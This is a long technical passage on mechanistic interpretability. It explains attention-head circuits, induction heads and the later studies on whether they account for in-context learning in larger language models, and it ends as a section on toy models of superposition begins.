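The first term is the zero-layer model again. Elhage and colleagues call it the direct path, because it runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding. The second term is the path through the head. With 12 heads there are 12 such terms, and the output of the model is the sum of all 13 paths. This exact rewriting works because the only non-linear step in the layer is the softmax that produces the proportions aᵢⱼ. (It ignores layer normalisation.)

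The proportions come from scores of their own. Leaving out a constant factor, the score for attention from position i to position j is the query at i multiplied by the key at j:

sᵢⱼ = (Q E tᵢ)ᵀ (K E tⱼ) = tᵢᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) tⱼ

A head in a one-layer model can be described by two matrices, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, Eᵀ Qᵀ K E, determines how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token. The OV circuit, U O V E, determines how attending to a particular earlier token affects every possible next token. The queries, keys and values have no meaning of their own. Doubling all the weights in K and halving all those in Q, for example, would change the keys and queries but not the attention.

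A thought experiment shows that one can study the two circuits separately. One first runs the model on a text and records where each head attends, then runs it again on the same text with those attention patterns held fixed. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens, so the OV circuits account for everything the heads contribute.

Together the two circuits describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier source token and, after any amount of other text, the current token and the one that follows it. In one of their examples, " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, the tokenizer splits the name into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". A researcher can find such a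 pattern by looking for large entries in the two matrices, without running the model.

### Why "keep in mind" also promotes "keep in bay"

The split into two circuits also explains a kind of mistake. Suppose one head handles the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The source token is "keep", the current token is "in" or "at", and the next token should be "mind" or "bay", respectively.

The QK circuit determines how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep". Say that both give it half of their attention. The OV circuit determines what attention to "keep" does to the next token. Say that full attention would add 4 to the score of "mind" and 4 to the score of "bay". The head's contribution is then the attention multiplied by the effect:

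| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| keep … at | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its softmax weight by e², or about 7.4, so the head makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely by the same factor as the real phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay".

Changing the numbers doesn't remove the problem. Let p and q be the attention from "in" and "at", and let m and b be the effects on "mind" and "bay". The two correct phrases get pm and qb, while the two wrong ones get pb and qm. Both pairs have the same product, since pm × qb = pb × qm. If the correct phrases each get 2, the values for the wrong ones must multiply to 4, so one can shrink only if the other grows. This happens because the OV circuit depends only on the source token, so its effect is the same whichever token is attending.

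Two heads could separate the phrases, with one connecting "in" to "mind" and the other "at" to "bay", but this would use a second head. The direct path could also lower the score of "bay" after every "in", whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues thought the error was probably a worthwhile tradeoff overall. They often found such errors in their one-layer models, though they picked their published examples to be interesting. They did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy, and left open whether larger models have them too.

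This result is modest and concerns a trivial mistake, but it traces the mistake to its cause in the weights, which the work on InceptionV1 rarely did. The weights show that "keep in bay" follows from two correct phrases and the structure of an attention head. Someone who saw only the model's output might suppose that it had learned the phrase from bad training text.

### How much of a one-layer model anyone understands

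The typical one-layer model has about 79 million weights, almost all of them in the embedding and unembedding. Expanding it gives 25 matrices, one for the direct path and two for each of the 12 heads. Each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, which would take 79 years to read at one per second. Together they have 62.5 billion entries, nearly 800 times the number of weights in the model.

Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to that of a person who looks at the weights of an enormous linear regression, or who knows how to query a large database. They fully understood the algorithm and could explain every number in terms of tokens, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind at once.

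Even individual entries can mislead. A head may have a zero where one would expect a large value because another head already produces that effect. Attention scores for different current tokens also aren't directly comparable, because softmax turns each token's scores into proportions separately. So the large entries are useful for finding examples, but a list of them doesn't describe the model.

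The researchers therefore needed ways to summarise whole matrices, and they began with copying. In the OV circuits, they saw that most heads in one-layer models used much of their capacity to raise the score of whatever token they attended to. Copying is useful because text that has mentioned a rare name once is likely to mention it again.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used eigenvalues to measure copying without reading billions of matrix entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an OV circuit, these directions are combinations of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attention to a combination raises the scores of the same combination, which is roughly copying. Random matrices have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but in a one-layer model,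 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues. Inspection by eye gave the same result.

The measure isn't watertight. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

[ −1  3 ]
[ −2  4 ]

Its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, yet the top left entry is −1, so attention to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1. Eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues do guarantee that tokens raise their own scores on average. Elhage and colleagues point out that such exceptions exist and treat the measure as strong evidence of copying rather than proof. The finding that 10 of 12 heads copy therefore describes the general tendency of those heads and leaves out most of what is in their matrices.

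### Two layers: heads that build on heads

Heads in the second layer read a residual stream to which the first layer has already added its output. Elhage and colleagues call the use of this output "composition" and distinguish three kinds, according to which of the head's inputs it affects. Without composition, the second layer would just provide 12 more heads for storing skip-trigrams.

Nanda explained the three kinds of composition on AXRP with an imagined head completing the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The final token, "of", carries almost no information by itself. If earlier heads have added the information that a city name should come next, a later head can use it in its query (Q-composition). If earlier parts of the model have marked "Tower" as belonging to a famous European landmark, the later head can use this in the key and attend to that token (K-composition).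 If the residual stream at "Tower" also includes the landmark's location in Paris, the head can carry that forward in its value (V-composition).

V-composition only passes along information that another head has moved, so two heads linked this way act like one combined head, which the paper calls a virtual attention head. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 12 × 12 = 144 of them. Adding the direct path and the 24 single heads gives 169 paths from input to output, or (1 + 12)². Each further layer multiplies the number by 13. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers would have around 10¹⁰⁷ paths, even with only 12 heads per layer and no MLP layers. Nanda agreed with Filan that nobody could interpret a full expansion like this. He said the aim is to find the things worth understanding and trace the paths that lead to them.

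In the two-layer model that Olah and Nanda analysed, most heads did not take part in any substantial composition. But the induction heads, several heads in the second layer, all composed with the same first-layer head.

### Building an induction head

Suppose a repeating text begins "blue fox ran blue". The next token should be "fox". A person can easily see this by finding the earlier "blue" and checking what came after it.

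A one-layer model can't do this for arbitrary words. To copy "fox", a head at the second "blue" must attend to "fox". But in the first layer the key at "fox" depends only on the token "fox" (and perhaps on its position), so it contains no information about the preceding word. The QK circuit could store a general link between "blue" and "fox" learned from the training data, but this wouldn't help with a pair of words that had never occurred together.

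Two heads in successive layers solve the problem. The head in the first layer always attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the stream, in dimensions that other parts of the model leave mostly free. The stream at "fox" then contains two pieces of information: this token is "fox", and the token before it was "blue". The head in the second layer computes its query from the current token and its key from the *previous* token. At the second "blue", suppose that a match scores 10 and anything else scores 0:

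| Position | Token | Previous token, from the first layer | Score for the query "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | 0 |
| 2 | fox | blue | 10 |
| 3 | ran | fox | 0 |
| 4 | blue | ran | 0 |

Softmax gives position 2 e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 3), or about 99.99%, of the attention. The second head's OV circuit copies, so it raises the score of the token at that position, "fox". If the text continues with "fox", the query becomes "fox", the match moves to position 3, and the model predicts "ran".

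The same thing appears in the algebra. Let O′ and V′ belong to the previous-token head. After the first layer, the stream at position j is E tⱼ + O′ V′ E tⱼ₋₁. Ignoring for now whatever the first layer wrote at position i, the attention score in the second layer is

sᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) tⱼ + tᵢᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K O′ V′ E) tⱼ₋₁

The first term compares the current token with the token at j, as in a one-layer model. The second term, which comes from K-composition, compares the current token with the token at j − 1. If the matrix in the second term's brackets has large values for pairs of identical tokens, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

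When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to a special token at the start and does almost nothing. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where "Dursley" and "Potters" are each split into several tokens, the model's induction heads helped complete the names once they had appeared.

Nanda suggested on the podcast AXRP that training produces induction heads because text is full of repetition, while most next tokens are otherwise hard to predict. If a passage of 30 tokens occurs twice and the model recognises the repeat after five, it can predict the other 25 with near certainty. Induction heads are also easy to spot because each token in the second copy attends the same distance back, which forms a diagonal stripe in a plot of the attention pattern.

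### Three checks on the mechanism

The Harry Potter passage is weak evidence because it is a single famous paragraph, and the model could have memorised parts of it or relied on common English word pairs. Elhage and colleagues therefore drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the resulting sequence three times, so knowing which words usually go together could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. This is a hard test of what the heads do, because such sequences look nothing like the training text.

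To test how induction heads work, the researchers used eigenvalues to check two predictions of the proposed mechanism. The matrix that compares the current token with the token before each earlier position should match each token to itself, and the OV circuit should copy. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, so they considered whether the result might be circular. They concluded that it wasn't, since strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues, and their selection method did not favour copying in the OV circuit.

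The third check concerned the 144 virtual attention heads. Each seemed unimportant by itself, but together they might matter. An ordinary ablation can't remove them, because a virtual head has no output of its own to set to zero. It exists only as a term in the expanded equation. The researchers got around this by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
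2. Run it with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The resulting error reflects the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the patterns fixed, this time adding the outputs saved in step 2. These come from heads that received only the original embeddings, so the error now reflects the direct path and single heads.
4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3, which brings in pairs of heads.

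The improvement from one run to the next measures how much paths of each length contribute. Pairs of heads added little in this model. Most of the benefit from single heads came from the second layer, where the induction heads are. The researchers concluded that V-composition was a low priority for understanding the model, but warned that it might matter more in larger models, where virtual heads greatly outnumber real ones.

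### The composition they missed

The paper first reported that the two-layer model had a very simple structure, in which the only significant composition was K-composition with a single previous-token head. After publication, the team found a bug in its software and added a correction.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured composition by multiplying the matrices of a first-layer head with those of a second-layer head and computing the size of the product relative to the sizes of the two parts. Size here meant the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Because the matrices were huge, the software used a shortcut that changes the order of multiplication. This preserves the non-zero eigenvalues, which are the same for AB and BA, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let A be a 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros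 elsewhere, and let B be a 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. AB contains only zeros, so its norm is 0, while BA contains a single 1, so its norm is 1.

The software had accidentally measured how much an induction head's query used the same subspace that the first-layer head had written to. Matching a token with an earlier copy of itself requires this overlap, so the faulty measure clearly picked out the basic induction mechanism and filtered out everything else. The corrected diagram still showed strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads relied on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

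None of the three checks would have caught the error. Heads that match several tokens also succeed on repeated random sequences. The eigenvalue test covered the term involving the known previous-token head. The ablation held all attention patterns fixed, so it could not show how the model had computed them, as Elhage and colleagues had pointed out.

Nanda gave AXRP another reason for thinking that the claim about K-composition alone was "probably just wrong". Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, had studied induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation by replacing activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. By his account, the heads performed much worse when the researchers restricted them to matching a single token exactly, and significantly better with access to several recent tokens on both sides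 of the comparison. For example, if the headline "Red cat found in Berkeley" appears again above the article, a second "Red cat found in" is strong evidence of repetition, while a second "in" alone is weak evidence because the word is so common. Using the stronger evidence requires context in the head's query as well as its key, which means Q-composition. Ignoring the first layer's output at position i in the equation for sᵢⱼ above leaves this out.

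Nanda had not checked these results himself, and he noted that Redwood's model was not the one in the paper. He thought the simple mechanism was correct and important but incomplete. Even so, the team had designed the model to be easy to understand, with only 24 heads and no MLP layers, and still missed part of how its most important circuit worked. The faulty result was easy to accept because it was so simple. Removing most of a transformer's parts made the equations manageable but did not make the researchers' tools reliable.

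### What the simplification left out

Elhage and colleagues estimated that their methods could explain only a small portion of a large language model. They called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness. They thought they could explain less than the one third of the parameters that lies outside those layers, because many attention heads can be understood only together with the MLP layers they interact with.

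The path expansion fails at an MLP layer because the layer's non-linear function prevents researchers from multiplying the matrices through it. They can still trace which tokens and heads activate a neuron in the first MLP layer, and how a neuron in the last one affects the output scores. To go further, they need to know what individual neurons represent, as they did in InceptionV1, but they couldn't interpret most neurons in language models. The team suspected superposition was the cause, and later developed ways to separate the overlapping features.

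The toy transformers of 2021 were tractable largely because they had no MLP layers, and their small size mattered less. In January 2024, Anthropic published a note on attempts to understand very small networks that classify handwritten digits. Even with a single hidden layer, these networks looked inscrutable, and the researchers eventually gave up and went straight to language models. They observed that the field had had little success with MLP layers in small but real networks, though it had reverse engineered parts of the much more sophisticated InceptionV1. Superposition might explain this, or small models might be peculiar in some way.

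The toy models also kept information about each token's position out of the residual stream. Many transformers add this information to the stream at the start, but the toy models added it only when computing queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues note that position information in the stream makes a second algorithm for induction possible, in which heads pass positions to one another like addresses in a computer's memory. The toy models could not have learned this algorithm, so its absence from them is not evidence that other transformers lack it.

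They nevertheless expected part of the work to carry over to full transformers. Attention heads in those models still read from the residual stream and write to it, and they had found circuits there that consisted only of heads and embeddings. They also reported that large models form many induction heads, again built on K-composition with a previous-token head, but left the evidence to a second paper. The forum post *Transformer Circuits* raised the question of how, even if this was true, such a simple mechanism could produce the more complex ways in which large models learn from the text in their context.

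## Induction heads: a small-model finding tested in larger language models

Anthropic published the promised second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in March 2022. In it, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is when a model uses earlier parts of its input to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. For example, a user can show a model three translated sentences and get a translation of a fourth.

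The proposal combines three claims that need different evidence: that large models contain induction heads, that these heads work the way Elhage and colleagues had found in a two-layer model, and, most boldly, that they account for most of the in-context learning. A large model could have induction heads that work exactly as in the two-layer model and still learn from its context mainly by other means.

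### Thirty-four models and one score

The team analysed 34 transformers. They trained the small ones for this study, on about 10 billion tokens each. These had one to six layers, and only some had MLP layers. Six full-scale models, which Anthropic also used in other projects, ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

Elhage and colleagues had checked their induction heads by examining the weights. MLP layers make this much harder, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). Researchers can run this test on a model of any size, but passing it doesn't establish what mechanism a head uses or what else it does on ordinary text.

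The team measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss at a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss is 0.4 nats lower at token 500 than at token 50, the typical probability of the right token is higher by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, which is like going from 20% to 30%.

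Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues discussed this meaning but chose the loss-based measure because it did not depend on their choice of tasks. They acknowledged that the measure could not isolate specific behaviours.

### An abrupt change early in training

In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose suddenly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to show up as a bump in the model's average loss. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. In one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, the score never rose much.

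The team compared the model's predictions before and after the change, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The model got much better at finishing "Dursleys", which had already appeared in the text. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that repeats earlier sequences should cause both changes.

Still, induction heads could form at the same time as in-context learning improves without causing the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to use the output of one layer in another. This would allow induction heads to form, along with any other mechanism that needs several heads, and those other mechanisms might account for much of the improvement.

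The timing evidence is also weaker for large models. The team saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, at intervals that doubled each time. For most full-scale models, the snapshots nearest the change fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window. Two events that happen between the same two snapshots look simultaneous even if one came well before the other.

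### Moving the change and removing the heads

To get beyond correlation, the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. The altered models mixed information about the previous token directly into each key, so no earlier layer had to supply it. For each head, the key at position j became

kⱼ ← s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns in training. In the text "blue fox ran blue", a head with s = 0.1 has a key at "fox" that is 90% the key of "blue". The query from the second "blue" can therefore find "fox" without a previous-token head.

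With this change, a one-layer model went through the phase change, which an ordinary one-layer model did not, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than the unmodified version. If induction heads were only one of several important causes, one would expect part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time. However, the team trained altered models with only one or two layers. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but that other mechanisms might also contribute in larger models.

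The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 attention-head ablations. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

The ablations were harder to interpret in small models with MLP layers. In these models, in-context learning can come from attention and MLP layers working together, so the damage from removing a head doesn't show how much the head contributes by itself. Two heads with the same function can also compensate for each other, so that removing either one has little effect and each looks unimportant. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect to removing the others, and the researchers could not explain why.

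They had no ablations for the full-scale models.

### How the evidence weakens with size

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence and published the grades. For each kind of model, they listed the best support for two statements:

| Statement | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
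| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

This table shows the risk of starting with toy models. The most important conclusion is about large models, but the methods that gave the strongest evidence were not available there. The researchers could not read the mechanism from the weights because of the MLP layers, and they had not removed any heads. They relied on measurements that looked similar at every size, and argued that a shared mechanism was the simplest explanation. They asked where any change between small and large models could be, and why none of their measurements would have shown it.

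Perhaps their main measurement could not detect it. After the phase change, the in-context learning score was about the same in a small two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models did predict better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. Olsson and colleagues listed the constant score among their unexplained findings. It could mean that the mechanism is the same at all sizes, or that the score misses whatever large models do differently.

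"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also examined some individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. All of them passed the random-token test, and two also did something more abstract. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the corresponding word in another language, even where the word order differed. The other handled an invented task of labelling pairs of words with a number from 0 to 3. For example, "June grape" (a month and a fruit) was 1, and "blue pear" (a colour and a fruit) was 3. On such problems, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples from the right category, compared with about a quarter expected by chance.

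These heads make it plausible that a copying mechanism could develop into something more general. But the researchers presented three of the model's 1,600 heads (40 in each of 40 layers) as anecdotal examples.

### Do large models have induction heads?

Induction heads also appear in larger language models, and other groups have confirmed this in models that Anthropic did not train. Yin and Steinhardt measured prefix matching in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found broadly similar scores at all sizes (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best induction head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a similar test, where a random head would score about 0.01.

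The finding about when induction heads form has also held up. Seven of the models Yin and Steinhardt studied belong to Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. Induction heads appeared in these models at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so the heads appeared after roughly 2 billion, close to the window in Anthropic's models.

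In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asked what carries over when researchers say that two models have the same component. Two heads might perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit in the same place, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights. A claim that they are the same may hold in only some of these senses.

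Trott tested two of them, timing and position, on previous-token heads, which supply the first half of the usual induction circuit. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting points. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and measured each head's average attention to the previous token.

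Strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four model sizes, and a single curve fitted to the strongest head in every model explained 95% of the variation. Models of the same size followed almost identical paths, with an average correlation of 0.99, and the correlation between models of different sizes was 0.95. However, in larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and ended up with a higher share of attention on the previous token.

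The heads' position was much less predictable than their timing. Among the 14-million-parameter models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and there was little consistency between model sizes. A researcher who finds a previous-token head in one model can predict fairly well when one will form in another, but still has to search for it, even if the two models have the same design and data.

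Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. The four model sizes also share an architecture and a training set, so, as he acknowledged, this is about the easiest case for generalisation one could choose.

Induction heads are also an easy case. Trott points out that researchers did not define their function in terms of human concepts. It concerns sequences of tokens, which are what a language model works on. Finding repetitions is an obvious way to predict the next token, so it would help almost any transformer trained on text. The presence of induction heads in large models is therefore weak evidence that other findings from toy models will transfer.

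### Do they work the same way?

The circuit in the two-layer model uses a previous-token head and then an induction head. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 instead use a position-based method, which Elhage and colleagues had described as possible. For example, in "blue fox ran blue", an earlier head attends from the second "blue" to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to "fox" at position 2.

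Both methods pass the random-token test, so the behavioural definition does not distinguish between the two circuits, one of which the toy models could not have learned.

The best evidence on models in commercial use comes from just one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They used sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features, then rewrote each attention score as a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at the current token with a feature at the earlier token. The largest terms show which feature pairs lead a head to attend to a particular token.

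They found a version of both steps. Some heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", so the model represents at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Other heads attend from the second "Aunt" back to the first "Sally" and carry the name forward.

However, attention depended on different information than in the toy model. In the two-layer model, the first head attends to the previous token, whatever it is. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attention score depended mainly on a match between a first name and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr". In the second step, the heads matched both names in general and the names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads could match at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

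In a second prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", the original mechanism supplied part of the attention score. At the second "Mary", it matched "Mary" with a feature for "the token after Mary", exactly as an induction head in a two-layer model does. Features for the names of aunts and uncles contributed independently, and there were several other contributions. Kamath and colleagues called even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. Their intervention also had to cover roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, probably because later heads compensated for the altered ones. Their analysis left out the effect of position, which must matter when a text mentions several aunts.

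Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, looked at the same model's heads on ordinary text. They found induction heads in every layer. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for example across languages, between opposites, or between the first items of two lists.

One of these heads works on rhymes. When a line of verse ends with "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The largest term in its attention score matches the "ea" sound at the end of the current line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, and literal and loose induction differed only in where the head attended.

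This is good support for part of what Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022. They had guessed that the more abstract heads would match and copy abstract features instead of exact tokens, and the matching in the rhyming head works this way. But it is one example, which the researchers chose because the analysis went smoothly. They also found that a head's behaviour on ordinary text is rarely what a narrow task suggests. For example, a head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions had a much broader role in repeating relevant content.

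MLP layers may also matter, even for simple copying. *Reading Without a Reader* compared removing the top induction head with removing the MLP layer at the same depth. In the smallest Pythia model tested, removing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer lowered it by 2.16. An account of the attention heads alone therefore leaves out something the model needs, although the result doesn't show that the MLP layer performs induction, because removing a whole layer is a much cruder intervention than removing one head.

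The two-step design therefore also appears in at least one production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but as one part of a larger process. A researcher who knew only the two-layer circuit would know roughly what to look for in that model, but could not predict which tokens its heads attend to.

### Do they account for most in-context learning?

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with a rival type, function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Suppose a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with "Egypt". To score a head, the researchers averaged its output over many correct prompts of this kind. They then shuffled the capitals, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's usual output with the average. If this made "Cairo" more likely, the head got a high score.

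The two groups of heads were mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This relationship makes a simple ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell more than when they removed random heads, as other groups had found. But some of the removed heads also carried task information, so the researchers repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. Likewise, they spared the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. They tested 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, removing 1% to 20% of all heads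 by replacing each removed head's output with its average.

In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and they were similar in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

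Using the loss-based score from 2022 reversed the result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from what they measured.

Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning, as a simple mechanism that helps a model learn a better one. In the Pythia models, function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000, long after induction heads, and many of them had started out with high induction scores. They never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head.

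Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how much few-shot learning depends on this early stage. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, one normally and the other with every token that an induction head could have predicted left out of the training loss. In "blue fox ran blue fox", for example, they excluded the second "fox" because "blue fox" had already occurred. They excluded 31.7% of the tokens this way. They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying it, such as naming a capital.

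| Measure | Normal training | Copyable tokens left out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point (of 128) | 12 | 1 |
| Average few-shot accuracy, ordinary prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Average few-shot accuracy, when no example has the same answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model that had little reason to copy learned these tasks about as well as the normal model and at about the same time, but without the phase change. Some of the normal model's accuracy on ordinary prompts came from copying answers that happened to appear among the examples. For a third model, the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random. It still copied well (93.5%) at step 5,000, so having less training signal does not explain the difference.

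The loss-based score rose suddenly in the normal model and got worse over training in the other model, although both learned the tasks. Şahin and colleagues concluded that the score mainly tracks copying. When they calculated it only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise in the normal model disappeared.

Some copying ability survived, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with no induction at all would learn the tasks. Accuracy was low for both models, averaging around 20%. Larger models or harder tasks might give different results, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

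Studies from 2026 mostly support the split between the two measures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss-based score. The two unusual models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one, so the balance between the two types of head depends on architecture as well as size.

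*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text, removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores caused a substantial drop in in-context learning. Some of the heads selected this way may also have been function-vector heads, a problem Yin and Steinhardt had tried to avoid. The task also involved speech, where matching earlier sounds may matter more.

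The claim that induction heads account for most few-shot learning has failed in the larger models where researchers have tested it most carefully. It has done better when in-context learning is defined as Olsson and colleagues defined it, as improvement in predicting later tokens. Induction heads clearly contribute to that improvement, but the comparisons with function-vector heads don't establish that induction heads account for most of it in large models.

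The causal result from small attention-only models was probably correct for those models. But Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and suggested that it might be too small for function-vector heads to form. If so, studying models of that size or smaller could not have revealed the mechanism that matters most for few-shot learning in larger ones.

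## Synthetic models of superposition, 2022

The attention-only transformers of 2021 were tractable because they had no MLP layers, but leaving these out only postponed the problem of unreadable neurons. The leading explanation was superposition, which would account for why the car feature in InceptionV1 moved into neurons that mainly detect dogs. As far as the team at Anthropic knew, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in any network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to do so with networks trained on synthetic data instead of words or images.

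It is hard to show that a layer of a trained language model holds more features than neurons, because nobody knows what the model's features are. A neuron might respond to both cats and cars because the layer has too few neurons to represent them separately, or because the two share a property that people overlook. Elhage and colleagues generated the features themselves, so they had a full list of them.

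The researchers also studied superposition because they hoped eventually to list every feature in a model, as a step towards showing, for example, that it has no circuit for deliberate deception. If a model had no superposition, listing its neurons would be enough. They used toy networks as a first check on whether superposition is possible at all, because if it weren't, they could drop the hypothesis.

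### A network that copies its input

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A number might stand for a floppy ear or a mention of a particular famous person, but nothing in the data gives it that meaning. Each feature is active with probability p. An active feature has a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and an inactive one is 0. The network squeezes the n numbers through a hidden layer with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the originals:

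h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in the hidden layer that represents feature i. The network uses the same matrix, transposed, to read the features back out, so there is no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature and summed over the inputs:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

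Importance stands for how much a feature would help with a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful for telling dog breeds apart.

The researchers also trained a version without the ReLU. However rare the features were, it kept the m most important ones and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active, but not when features were rare. With five features and two hidden dimensions, it stored four features at p = 0.2, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

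### Two features in one dimension

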